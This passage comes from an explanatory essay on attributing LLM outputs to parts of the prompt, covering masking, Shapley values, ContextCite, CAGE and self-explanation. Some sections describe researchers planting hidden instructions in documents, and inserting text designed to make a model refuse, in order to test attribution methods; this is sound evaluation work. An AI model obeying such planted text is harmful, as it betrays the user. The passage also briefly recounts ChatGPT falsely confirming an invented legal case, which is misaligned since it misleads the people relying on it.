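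The algorithm first samples the original prompt and stops if the score does not exceed the threshold. Otherwise it masks each unit in turn and samples again. If masking a unit on its own lowers the score far enough, that unit is an explanation. The algorithm then masks the remaining units in sets of increasing size, starting with pairs. Among sets of equal size, it first tries those whose members had the lowest scores when masked individually. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. In the experiments, it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

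Goethals and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 1 billion.

| Characteristic | Prompts | Units masked | Samples per version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news story | News headlines | Words | 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Toxic text | Opening words of sentences from a toxicity dataset | Words | 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Negative sentiment | Long story prompts | Sentences | 10 | Average score of 0 |

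In the political study, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning stories, a direction they describe as arbitrary. One headline was about RFK Jr. challenging Trump to a debate after a "Democrat plant" accusation. Each model wrote a right-leaning story from it in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count to 0, and masking the word "to" reduced it to 1.

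They then tested whether the words they had found would predict new cases. From 21,382 unused headlines, they chose the 100 that contained the most of the top 20 words. OLMo's stories from these headlines leaned right 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the rate fell to 31.4 percent. The first comparison is good evidence that the words help predict the model's behaviour on other prompts. The second is harder to interpret, because rewording a headline may lower the rate whichever words are replaced, and they did not check this by replacing 20 other words with synonyms.

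The individual explanations are less reliable than the aggregate result, because with only ten samples per version, some explanations could be due to chance. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning stories 80 percent of the time and masking a word has no effect. Ten new samples will still contain five or fewer right-leaning stories about 3 percent of the time. If the headline has ten such words, the algorithm has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one false explanation. That chance rises to 80 percent if the headline leads to right-leaning stories only 70 percent of the time. Explanations that barely reach the threshold therefore need a second test, but a fall from 8 of 10 to 0 of 10 is very unlikely to be luck.

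To study toxicity, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each on both models and examined the prompts that most often led to toxic text. Most prompts never produced any, and OLMo's overall rate of toxic text was 0.6 percent. Llama's worst prompt, which ended in "band of merry Trump-", led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 3 of 100 for OLMo.

They also tested whether the explanations could help people find prompts that make a model misbehave. They had another model write 100 new prompts around five words taken at random from the explanations, and OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0 percent of the time. With 100 prompts written around five words taken at random from the full text of the worst prompts, the figure was 2.3 percent. If the reported standard deviations are across prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 0.7-point difference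 is no evidence that the explanations helped.

The sentiment study included a long argument about rights in which someone had replaced the original subject with dog ownership. Its average negativity score was 0.96 for Llama and 0.99 for OLMo, out of a maximum of 1. Masking two sentences, one calling any infringement on dog ownership immoral and one condemning coercion against a person's dog, brought both scores to 0.00. Explanations in this study averaged just over two sentences, while those in the other two studies were mostly single words.

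This time the researchers also paraphrased random sentences for comparison. Paraphrasing the sentences the algorithm had identified reduced OLMo's average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself rather than from the choice of sentences. The researchers note that in 31.6 percent of cases the random sentence was also in an explanation, and that the model they used for paraphrasing may make any text more cheerful.

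Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to explaining a model's default behaviour. If a model leans right whatever the headline, no mask will change its stories, so the algorithm will find nothing. They point out that this failure suggests the cause lies in the model. But the algorithm has a 60-second limit, so it may also find nothing because it ran out of time before trying the right combination.

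### When two instructions each suffice

Testing combinations of edits matters most when a prompt contains more than one sufficient cause. In an invented example, a shop's chatbot keeps answering delivery questions without giving a date. Its system prompt contains two relevant lines, "Never promise a delivery date" and "Send all delivery questions to the phone team". The investigator samples 30 responses to each of four versions of the prompt.

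| Lines in the prompt | Replies without a date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Only "Never promise a delivery date" | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Only "Send all delivery questions to the phone team" | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Neither | 3 of 30 | 10% |

The output was overdetermined, so if she had removed only one line at a time, she would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. The estimated effect of removing one line is 0, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.103. The 95 percent interval runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points.

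Removing both lines lowers the rate by 70 points, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/30) ≈ 0.091. The interval runs from about 52 to 88 points. This simple formula is rough when a count is as low as 3. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better, gives 47 to 82 points. By either method, the two lines together have a large effect.

More samples would not have corrected her mistake. With about 490 samples of each version, the interval around zero would narrow to plus or minus 5 points, and she would be even more confident that neither line mattered. The estimate is accurate for removing one line while the other stays. She is wrong to infer that the lines do nothing, because adding either one to a prompt that contains neither raises the rate by 70 points.

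Adding up the effects of removing each line can also overstate their combined effect. If the behaviour needed both lines, removing either would lower the rate by the full 70 points, and the two effects would add up to 140. One way to divide the 70 points between the lines is to use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

The political study by Goethals and colleagues has a case similar to the delivery example. Llama wrote right-leaning stories in 10 of 10 runs from the headline "IMF warns of ongoing inflation risk to global economy". Masking either "IMF" or "warns" alone left the count above five, but masking both reduced it to zero. An investigator who masked one word at a time and looked for a drop to five or fewer would have missed both words.

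Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten lines have 1,024 combinations, which would take 30,720 runs at 30 samples each. Testing only the 45 pairs would take 1,350 runs. It takes fewer runs to remove a large block of text first and then, if the rate changes, restore parts of it to see which ones bring the behaviour back. Goethals and colleagues suggest a similar search that goes from chapters to sections to sentences.

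### Deleting, masking and rewording

An investigator can answer different questions about the refused refund by changing the line "Sales of clearance items are final" in different ways.

| Edit | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the line | What would the model do if the shop had never written this rule? |
| Mask the line | What would it do if it could tell that some text was hidden here? |
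| Replace it with a paraphrase | Does the effect depend on these exact words? |
| Replace it with "Clearance items can be returned" | What would it do under the opposite rule? |

Deleting the rule and replacing it with its opposite may well give different results. Without any rule, the model relies on whatever it learned about refunds in training, which may be to refuse most of them. The refusal rate might then fall only slightly after deletion but to almost zero under the opposite rule. Only deletion shows the staff what would have happened if the developer had not added the line.

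The mask can also affect the model's output because it is itself text. In the toxicity study, masking any one of "a", "of" and "merry" in Llama's worst prompt reduced the number of toxic outputs from 27 in 100 to 0. The drop is far too large to be chance, but it seems unlikely that the word "of" caused the toxicity. The underscores used as a mask may have broken up a familiar phrase or made the text look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with a special masking token, but that token is also a mask and could affect the output too. A better control would be to insert underscores between two words without hiding anything. If the toxic outputs disappear again, the underscores are the cause.

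Deleting a sentence can also leave a strange prompt. If a later sentence refers to "the exception above" and the exception is deleted, the model may respond to the dangling reference. The developer can avoid this by writing the prompt as she would have if she had never had the rule in mind, which means removing the later reference too. This makes the prompt more natural but changes two sentences instead of one.

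### Edits that change several things at once

Changing a single number in a prompt can change several other details that a model fills in. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer considering one of 40 supermarket products. They varied the price from zero to twice the normal level and sampled each prompt 50 times. When they asked for missing details, a higher price led the model to give higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, as well as a later expiry date.

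The assumptions may have distorted the simulated purchases. As a product's price rose, fewer of about 1,000 human respondents wanted it, while the model's purchase rate rose at first and then fell. Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt doesn't specify whether an experimenter set the price or the product merely happened to have that price, and that customers behave differently in the two cases. Outside experiments, a high price often comes with other differences, and a model trained on records of ordinary life may predict purchases as if those differences were present.

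One remedy is to state the other facts in the prompt so that they cannot vary. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product in the Coca-Cola example, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its competitor. Real shoppers are less attentive, and the researchers think that mentioning the competing price made it unnaturally prominent. Telling the model that Coca-Cola's price was random worked better, reducing prediction error by 1 percent to more than 60 percent, depending on the model.

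*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) likewise warns that editing a prompt can bring in background assumptions that the researcher did not intend to vary. How much this matters depends on what a prompt-based account claims. In the kettle case, suppose that changing "clearance" to "full price" reduces refusals, partly because the model assumes that full-price goods are newer. It would be correct to say that the word "clearance" caused refusals, but partly wrong to say that the model was applying the shop's clearance policy, because some of the effect came from an assumption about the goods' age.

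Researchers who use a language model to make their edits face a similar problem, because the model may change more than they asked. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much features such as positive sentiment affect the scores given by reward models, which rate the quality of responses and help to train other models. It used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, with instructions to change only the sentiment, but GPT-4o also corrected typing errors almost every time. The difference in score between an original and its rewrite would therefore partly reflect the corrected errors.

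To solve this, the researchers have GPT-4o rewrite a negative response as a positive one, then rewrite the result as a negative one. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so both texts have corrected spelling. This removes the bias if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of sentiment. An investigator could similarly have a model rewrite a prompt's clearance line as a lenient rule, then rewrite that lenient rule as a strict one. She would then compare the refusal rates for the two rewritten versions.

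### Small changes in wording

Even a clean edit may have an effect that nobody can connect with the edit's meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which the best and worst wordings of the same requests differed by 45.48 points for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that the worst wording in that test was often impossible to predict.

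Running the same prompt repeatedly does not reveal whether its wording affects the output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same genetic data and two prompts with similar meanings, each asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models, each prompt produced nearly the same list every time, but the lists from the two prompts hardly overlapped.

Prompt sensitivity makes small effects hard to interpret. If deleting a line lowers the refusal rate by eight points, any trivial edit might have lowered it just as much. Prompt sensitivity also makes it harder for an account to meet the standard of stability under rewording.

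A defender of prompt-based accounts can reply that sensitivity is itself a finding about the model. On Woodward's theory, a full stop that changes how often a behaviour occurs is a cause of that behaviour, whether or not anyone can explain why. The finding is also useful, since a developer who learns that a refusal depends on a separator knows that her instructions don't reliably control the chatbot. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this reply with measurements of 50 open models. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with further training on example answers, and in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced it. Sensitivity that varies systematically with how a model was built is a property of the model, and an experimenter who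 averages it away loses information.

The reply is right, but it supports only a claim about this wording in this prompt, not yet one about the rule. Calling the sensitivity a finding also doesn't explain it. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tries to explain it by treating the model as a mathematical function and approximating how its output changes when the input changes slightly. This approach already goes beyond evidence from prompts alone.

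Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, offer a way to separate an effect of meaning from the ordinary effects of rewording. They asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The model answered yes to "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" in 87.0 percent of runs. When they changed "RA" to "R.A." and "great" to "a great man", it answered yes in 94.8 percent. With 168,700 samples of each question, the difference was certainly not due to chance, but most people would regard the two questions as the same.

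Their test therefore compares an edited question with a whole set of paraphrases of the original. If p′ is the yes-rate for the edited question and p₁ to pₘ are the rates for m paraphrases, the test calculates

T = the smallest of |p₁ − p′|, |p₂ − p′|, …, |pₘ − p′|

and counts the edit as meaningful only if T exceeds a chosen threshold. In one run, the estimated yes-rates for the paraphrases ranged from about 90 to 100 percent, and the threshold was 8.5 points. The test seldom flagged the change from "RA" to "R.A.", and it reliably flagged a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It needed more samples to detect a change to "geneticist", which had a smaller effect.

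The experiment took more than 20 million runs of a small model and cost about $200. A shop that wants to explain one chatbot's refusals needs far fewer runs if the effect is large. In the delivery example, the investigator could write five prompts that paraphrase the two instructions and five that omit them but vary in other trivial ways. At 30 samples each, this takes 300 runs. If 70 to 90 percent of replies give no date for every prompt with the instructions, and under 20 percent give no date for every prompt without them, differences in wording cannot account for the gap.

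## Scores that divide an output among parts of the prompt

The investigator in the delivery example already suspected two instructions. Someone with ten retrieved documents and a wrong answer may not know which part of the prompt to suspect, and resampling the model after every possible edit would take thousands of runs. Attribution methods narrow the search by giving each part of the prompt an attribution score, a number representing how much that part contributed to a given output. The investigator can then start with the few highest-scoring parts.

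Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named this problem "context attribution". They distinguish looking for text that caused the model to write a statement (contributive attribution) from looking for text that supports the statement (corroborative attribution). Only contributive scores concern why the model produced an output. If a chatbot misreads a returns policy and promises thirty days instead of fourteen, the misread sentence caused the answer, though no sentence supports it.

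### Scoring a text that already exists

In the experiments described so far, the model writes new outputs after each edit. Context attribution keeps the original output and measures how probable it would have been with a different prompt. The software gives the model the edited prompt followed by the old output, and reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of that output. The probability of the whole output is the product of these numbers. Since the product is usually tiny, researchers add the logarithms instead:

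log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + log p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) + … + log p(r_T | C, Q, r₁, …, r_{T−1})

Here R is the output, r₁ to r_T are its tokens, Q is the question, and C is the text under investigation, such as the retrieved documents. To score one sentence of the output, the software adds up only the terms for that sentence's tokens and keeps the earlier sentences as preceding text.

A single run gives this probability without sampling error, so the method works even for an output that appears once in a thousand draws. It requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services provide but some do not, according to *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025).

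However, the score measures the effect on only one exact wording. Suppose the shop's chatbot replied "Sorry, clearance items are final sale". Suppose also that deleting the clearance line lowers the probability of the word "clearance" from 0.8 to 0.01 and leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged. The reply becomes 80 times less probable, so its log-probability falls by 4.4 and the line gets a high score. But the model might still refuse just as often, in words such as "Sorry, we can't refund this item". The score would then explain why the reply mentioned clearance, but not why the customer got no refund.

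Only resampling can show whether the refusal would recur. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, therefore treats rescoring the old output and generating a new one as ways to answer different questions. To explain how often a behaviour occurs, an investigator can use attribution scores to find parts of the prompt that may affect it, then test those parts by resampling.

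### Three ways to calculate a score

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes each part of the text in turn:

score of part i = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without part i, Q)

This method needs one run for every part of the prompt. In one set of Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average article had 166 sentences and the longest had 872. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists some ways to reduce the compute needed, including reusing stored computations and substituting another model for the original.

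ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sentences at once.

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, giving each a 50 percent chance of staying.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original output and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), called a logit. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which makes them easier to fit with a straight-line formula.
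3. Repeat with new random selections. In their experiments, 32 were enough.
4. Fit a linear surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the logit from the sentences that remain:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if its sentence remains in the prompt and 0 if not. The weights w are the attribution scores, and b is the prediction for a prompt with none of the sentences.

One example had 98 sentences and 32 random selections, too few to determine 98 weights by ordinary regression. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d| and so sets most weights to zero. This works if few sentences matter. The number of selections needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total.

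The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the formula. For N parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S of the other parts, v is the quantity to divide (a log-probability or a behaviour rate), and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of these sets that are the same size as S. The formula averages how much v changes when part i is added to each set. The values of all the parts add up to the difference between v for the full text and v with every part removed.

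An exact calculation for 98 sentences would take about 3 × 10²⁹ runs. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a common approximation, which adds the parts one at a time in a random order, records the change at each step, and averages the changes over many orders. The estimates are poor with only a few orders, and using many again takes a large number of runs. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by calculating exact values for a simpler predictor, which chooses the next token by a vote among places in the text that resemble the current point in the output. These values describe how missing text affects the simpler predictor, so an investigator would have to check separately that the language model behaves the same way.

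The scores from all these methods also depend on how they remove a part of the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences, which can change what later sentences refer to. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves a gap where the token was and averages the output's probability over every token that could fill it, weighting each token by the probability the model gives it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability with the real token to this average. If the model gives the real token a high probability of filling the gap, the average is close to the original probability and the score is close to zero. The word "final" in "Sales of clearance items are final" might get a low score for this reason, even if deleting it would change the answer.

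### What an equal split hides

In the delivery example, the behaviour rate was 0.8 with either or both instructions and 0.1 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each instruction a score of 0. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding an instruction to an empty prompt and to a prompt that already contains the other:

φ = ½ × (0.8 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.35

Each instruction gets 0.35, and together they account for the full 0.70. This is more sensible than zero, but quite different prompts can produce the same score.

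| How the instructions work | Rate with both | With either alone | With neither | Leave-one-out score, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both are needed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A developer who wants the dates back needs to know which row describes her prompt. Deleting one instruction would have none of the effect she wants in the top row, half of it in the middle row and all of it in the bottom row. The Shapley value is the same in all three rows, but with only two instructions, she could tell them apart by also calculating the leave-one-out score.

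A linear surrogate has the same problem. If she fitted one to the four rates in the top row, without LASSO's penalty or the conversion to logits, each instruction would again get a weight of 0.35. The surrogate would predict rates of 0.275 with neither instruction, 0.625 with one and 0.975 with both, each wrong by 0.175. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that a linear surrogate may fail when several sources contain the same information.

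Leave-one-out can also miss contributions when nothing in the prompt is duplicated. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among AI agents that work together. In one case, the reference calculation gave three agents credits of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

### Two tests of a score

Researchers usually test attribution scores by removing text and checking whether the output's probability changes as the scores predict. The top-k log-probability drop measures the effect of removing the k parts with the highest scores:

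drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k parts, Q)

A larger drop means the method found more influential text. The linear datamodeling score covers the rest of the ranking. To calculate it, a researcher removes random selections of parts, adds up the scores of the parts that remain each time, and finds the rank correlation between these sums and the output's actual probabilities after the removals. A correlation of 1 means the sums put the removals in the same order as the actual probabilities.

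Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using two small models. With 32 runs per example, ContextCite matched or beat four other methods: one based on similarity in meaning, one on the model's attention weights, one on its gradients, and leave-one-out. The attention-based method nearly equalled ContextCite on one model but did poorly on the other.

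Passing these tests is good evidence that the scores predict how probable the same output becomes when someone deletes other parts of the same prompt. It is weaker evidence about how the parts work together. In the delivery example, the Shapley values would get the same rank correlation over the four possible prompts, 0.82, whether either instruction alone is enough or both are needed.

Methods also score better on tests that resemble them. Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method for k = 1, because it scores each part by the drop that the test measures. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods on three models and three datasets. ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had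 the largest top-1 drop in six. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked passages helped a model answer questions correctly, and the method from *TracLLM* was best in seven of nine settings.

Pan and colleagues found that SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values, identified more influential sentences than ContextCite when each method had 40 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. This may be partly because Pan and colleagues used the average log-probability per token for SHAP, while ContextCite used logits.

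They also checked the scores against sentences that people had marked as evidence for an answer. Their own method's top sentence was one of these 78 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for SHAP and 5.5 percent for a random ranking. This agreement is reassuring, but it tests corroboration, meaning whether the sentences support the answer, and a model can reach a well-supported answer without relying on those sentences.

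Tests with planted text are more direct, because the researcher knows the cause in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles, such as a command to begin the answer with certain words, and kept the cases in which the model obeyed. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. Some test sets were small, with 20 handwritten attacks in one and 22 computer-generated attacks in another. The method sometimes failed when the instruction changed only a detail. In one case, an instruction led the model to add a false claim about "10-ball" to its description of a pool player but otherwise changed little, and ContextCite did not rank that instruction first.

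### One method, several questions

Because a model's own words become part of its input, an attribution method can credit them as well as the prompt. Nguyen illustrates this with a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. Once the model has written "Le chien est", those words help predict "noir" because they show that an adjective should come next, but the word that accounts for the meaning of "noir" is "black" in the prompt.

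Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should also state an "attribution contract" with five parts:

- the quantity that the scores divide, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output to explain, which might be one token or a whole reply
- the process by which the model generates text
- the parts of the text that can receive credit.

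To test how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran a small open model on 120 factual questions and scored its short answers with Integrated Gradients. This method starts with an input in which every token is blank, moves gradually to the real input, and adds up how strongly the model's score for the next token responds to each input token along the way. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29 percent of it went to the model's own earlier words, 25 percent to the question and 10 percent to the system prompt. The remaining 36 percent went to formatting markers, mostly to one at the beginning that has no content.

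Nguyen then kept the model's earlier words in the input but gave them no credit. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their totals. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and on average only 56 percent of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing the quantity being divided had a similar effect. Scores based on a token's probability and scores based on the logarithm of that probability had a rank correlation of 0.47, even though the logarithm always rises with the probability.

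People often see most of the credit go to the model's own words and wrongly conclude that the prompt did not matter, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In Nguyen's example, a model includes a false fact in its summary of a document, and the attribution scores for that fact fall mainly on the words just before it in the summary. A developer decides that the document had nothing to do with the error and adjusts how the model generates text. But those scores only show which words helped to predict the next one. To find out whether a misleading sentence in the document contributed, the developer has to keep the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the document's sentences.

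The exact percentages apply to one method, one model and answers of at most 16 tokens, and would probably differ for a long report. The conclusion that the choices change the ranking is more reliable, because Nguyen changed one choice at a time on the same prompts.

Another result shows why an investigator should test a ranking rather than trust a method's mathematical guarantees. In theory, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the total change in the model's score for its answer between a blank input and the real one. With 200 steps between the two inputs, the median gap between the sum and that total was 47 percent of the total. The model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and most of the gap came from switches between sub-networks as the input changed from blank to real. Even so, deleting tokens in the order of their Integrated Gradients scores reduced the model's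 score for its answer faster than deleting them at random in 91 percent of cases.

### Influence that passes through earlier text

Excluding the model's own words avoids the self-attribution fallacy but causes another error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a biography and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the first sentence stays fixed while they score the second, removing the birth date from the biography may have no effect, because the model can still work out the age from the first sentence. The biography then gets a score near zero for a fact that came from it.

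Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE to recover this indirect influence. It first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each piece of generated text depends on everything before it, including earlier generated text. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each piece add up to 1. The result is a table A, which can also be drawn as a graph with arrows from earlier text to later text. CAGE then adds up the influence along every path:

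Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The table A contains the direct influence of one piece of text on another. A² contains influence that passes through one intermediate piece, A³ contains influence that passes through two, and so on. I is the identity matrix. The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it.

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes "This is a clearance item, so the sale is final. I can't offer a refund." Direct scores might attribute the second sentence 80 percent to the first and 20 percent to the customer's message. They might attribute the first sentence 90 percent to the clearance line in the prompt and 10 percent to the message. A method that counts only direct influence would give the clearance line no credit for the refusal. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the first sentence, so it gives the clearance line 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit and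 the message 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems that a model solved in several steps. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences and measured the proportion of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. This proportion was higher with CAGE than with direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 percent and a maximum of 134 percent. For one 4-billion-weight model, CAGE raised the proportion from 19 to 44 percent when scores were based on replacing sentences. The highest proportion in any comparison was only about 64 percent.

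CAGE also did best on every deletion test that Walker and Ewetz reported for the arithmetic problems. This is useful evidence because the tests measure the effect of deletion on the model's output, while the count of real sentences assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need.

CAGE makes assumptions that can mislead an investigator. If a line such as "Be generous to loyal customers" makes refusal less likely, CAGE changes its negative score to zero, so the scores don't show its effect. CAGE also rescales the credit for each piece of text to add up to 1, so it divides 100 percent of an answer among the parts of the prompt even if the model would have written the same thing without them. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a structured abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

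### When the model already knew the answer

A model may produce the same output with or without a document because it learned the relevant fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of software documentation stating that a certain command works in an older version of a program. A model that has already learned this will answer correctly without the documentation, so the sentence that supports the answer gets a score close to zero, as an unrelated sentence would.

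To study this under controlled conditions, they trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts held back from training. Four attribution methods ranked the passages for each model before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places carry most of the weight.

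They also adapted the methods to guess which passages came from the training texts, assuming that a relevant passage with little effect probably contained information the model had already learned. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. After training, the models could answer the test questions without any passages, so removing a passage that was not in the training texts may also have had little effect. That would make the two kinds of passage hard to tell apart.

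Trinh and colleagues regard the changes in ranking as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to show readers which evidence to check. But a contributive score should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. On Woodward's theory, a passage does not explain the output if removing it would change nothing, however relevant it is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already noted that supporting text can get a low score for this reason, and called the behaviour unintuitive. The changes in ranking are also hard to attribute to knowledge alone, since further training on any subject might change the rankings somewhat.

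A low score has at least three possible causes: the passage was irrelevant, the model already had the information, or another passage said the same thing. The third cause appears in the results for the untrained models. With the *TracLLM* method and the largest model, the top passage alone gave 86 percent of the accuracy improvement from all six passages. Removing it from the six lost only 25 percent of that improvement, presumably because the others contained much of the same information.

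An investigator can separate some of these causes by also running the question with none of the documents. If the model usually gives the same answer, the documents were not needed, and low scores for all of them are correct. If the answer changes but no single document has a high score, the documents probably duplicate or depend on one another, and she should remove them in groups.

### How a sentence mattered

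An attribution score can meet two of the six standards for a prompt-based account fairly well. The contrast is clear, because the score compares the prompt with and without a certain part, and an investigator who states an attribution contract has specified most of what stays fixed. Another standard requires a difference in the behaviour rate, which has to be measured by resampling, but the score measures a difference in the probability of one exact text.

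Scores do less well on the other standards. None of the tests described here measures whether rewording a sentence would change its score. The linear datamodeling score measures only how well the scores predict the effects of deleting parts of the same prompt. Someone who knows that the clearance line scored highest in the kettle conversation has no basis for predicting what the model will say about a full-price toaster without a hypothesis about why the line mattered. The method also doesn't account for what the listener already knows, so the top-ranked sentence may be one the developer wrote herself and has already considered.

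A ranking cannot supply the missing hypothesis, because sentences can get the same score for different reasons. The clearance line might have given the model a rule to follow, supplied a phrase to copy, or made the conversation resemble others that ended in refusal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words in a report of an American football game after a model had correctly stated that nobody scored in the third quarter. The highest score, 14.1, went to a word in "After a scoreless third quarter", and the second highest, 7.1, went to a word in "After a scoreless first quarter". The model might have come close to confusing the two quarters, or the repeated phrase might have made the word "scoreless" more likely. These explanations lead to different predictions about a report in which only the first quarter was scoreless, so an investigator could test them by writing such a report.

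The same researchers found a refusal that shows how scores and experiments can be used together. A model declined to summarise an encyclopedia article about Tupper Lake, a place in New York State, after they inserted text designed to make it refuse. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a protester against the Vietnam War who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when they removed the inserted text, so the attack was not needed to explain the refusal. They concluded that the model was avoiding a sensitive topic. This is plausible, but the score only identified the sentence and did not show why the model refused. They could test their conclusion by replacing that sentence with one about another sensitive subject, and then with a harmless one about the same man, and counting the refusals.

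## Asking the model which part of the prompt mattered

An attribution score can show that the clearance line mattered, but not why. The quickest way to get a reason is to ask the model. In the kettle case, the model gave the reason that the customer had sent no photograph of the damage. The staff have to decide how far to trust that explanation.

### A second run of the same model

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that what a model writes when asked to explain an output does not explain it at all. The model simply runs again, and the new text is not a report on the first run. In Sarkar's view, a real explanation would refer to the training data, weights or activations that produced the output. If the model can't access this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation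 in one message makes no difference, because the request may change the answer but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produced the answer.

Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked for an explanation should respond with a disclaimer that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its output.

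The argument assumes that the model lacks access, which is not obvious. In the usual design of a language model, each position in the text draws only on earlier positions. So if the customer asks for a reason in the same conversation, the clearance line produces the same activations as before, apart from rounding errors, and attention can carry information from them into the explanation. Generating the explanation in a second run doesn't rule out access, though the model may not use this information and may simply write a reason that shops often give.

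A statement can also be correct without drawing on the process it describes. A developer who reads the log may correctly guess that the clearance line caused the refusal without seeing any activations. The model could make the same guess from what it has learned about shops. Sarkar's standard is a description of the mechanism, while a prompt-based account is only a claim that the output depended on a feature of the prompt. He accepts that people's explanations of human behaviour usually work well enough, though they rarely mention psychological or neurological processes.

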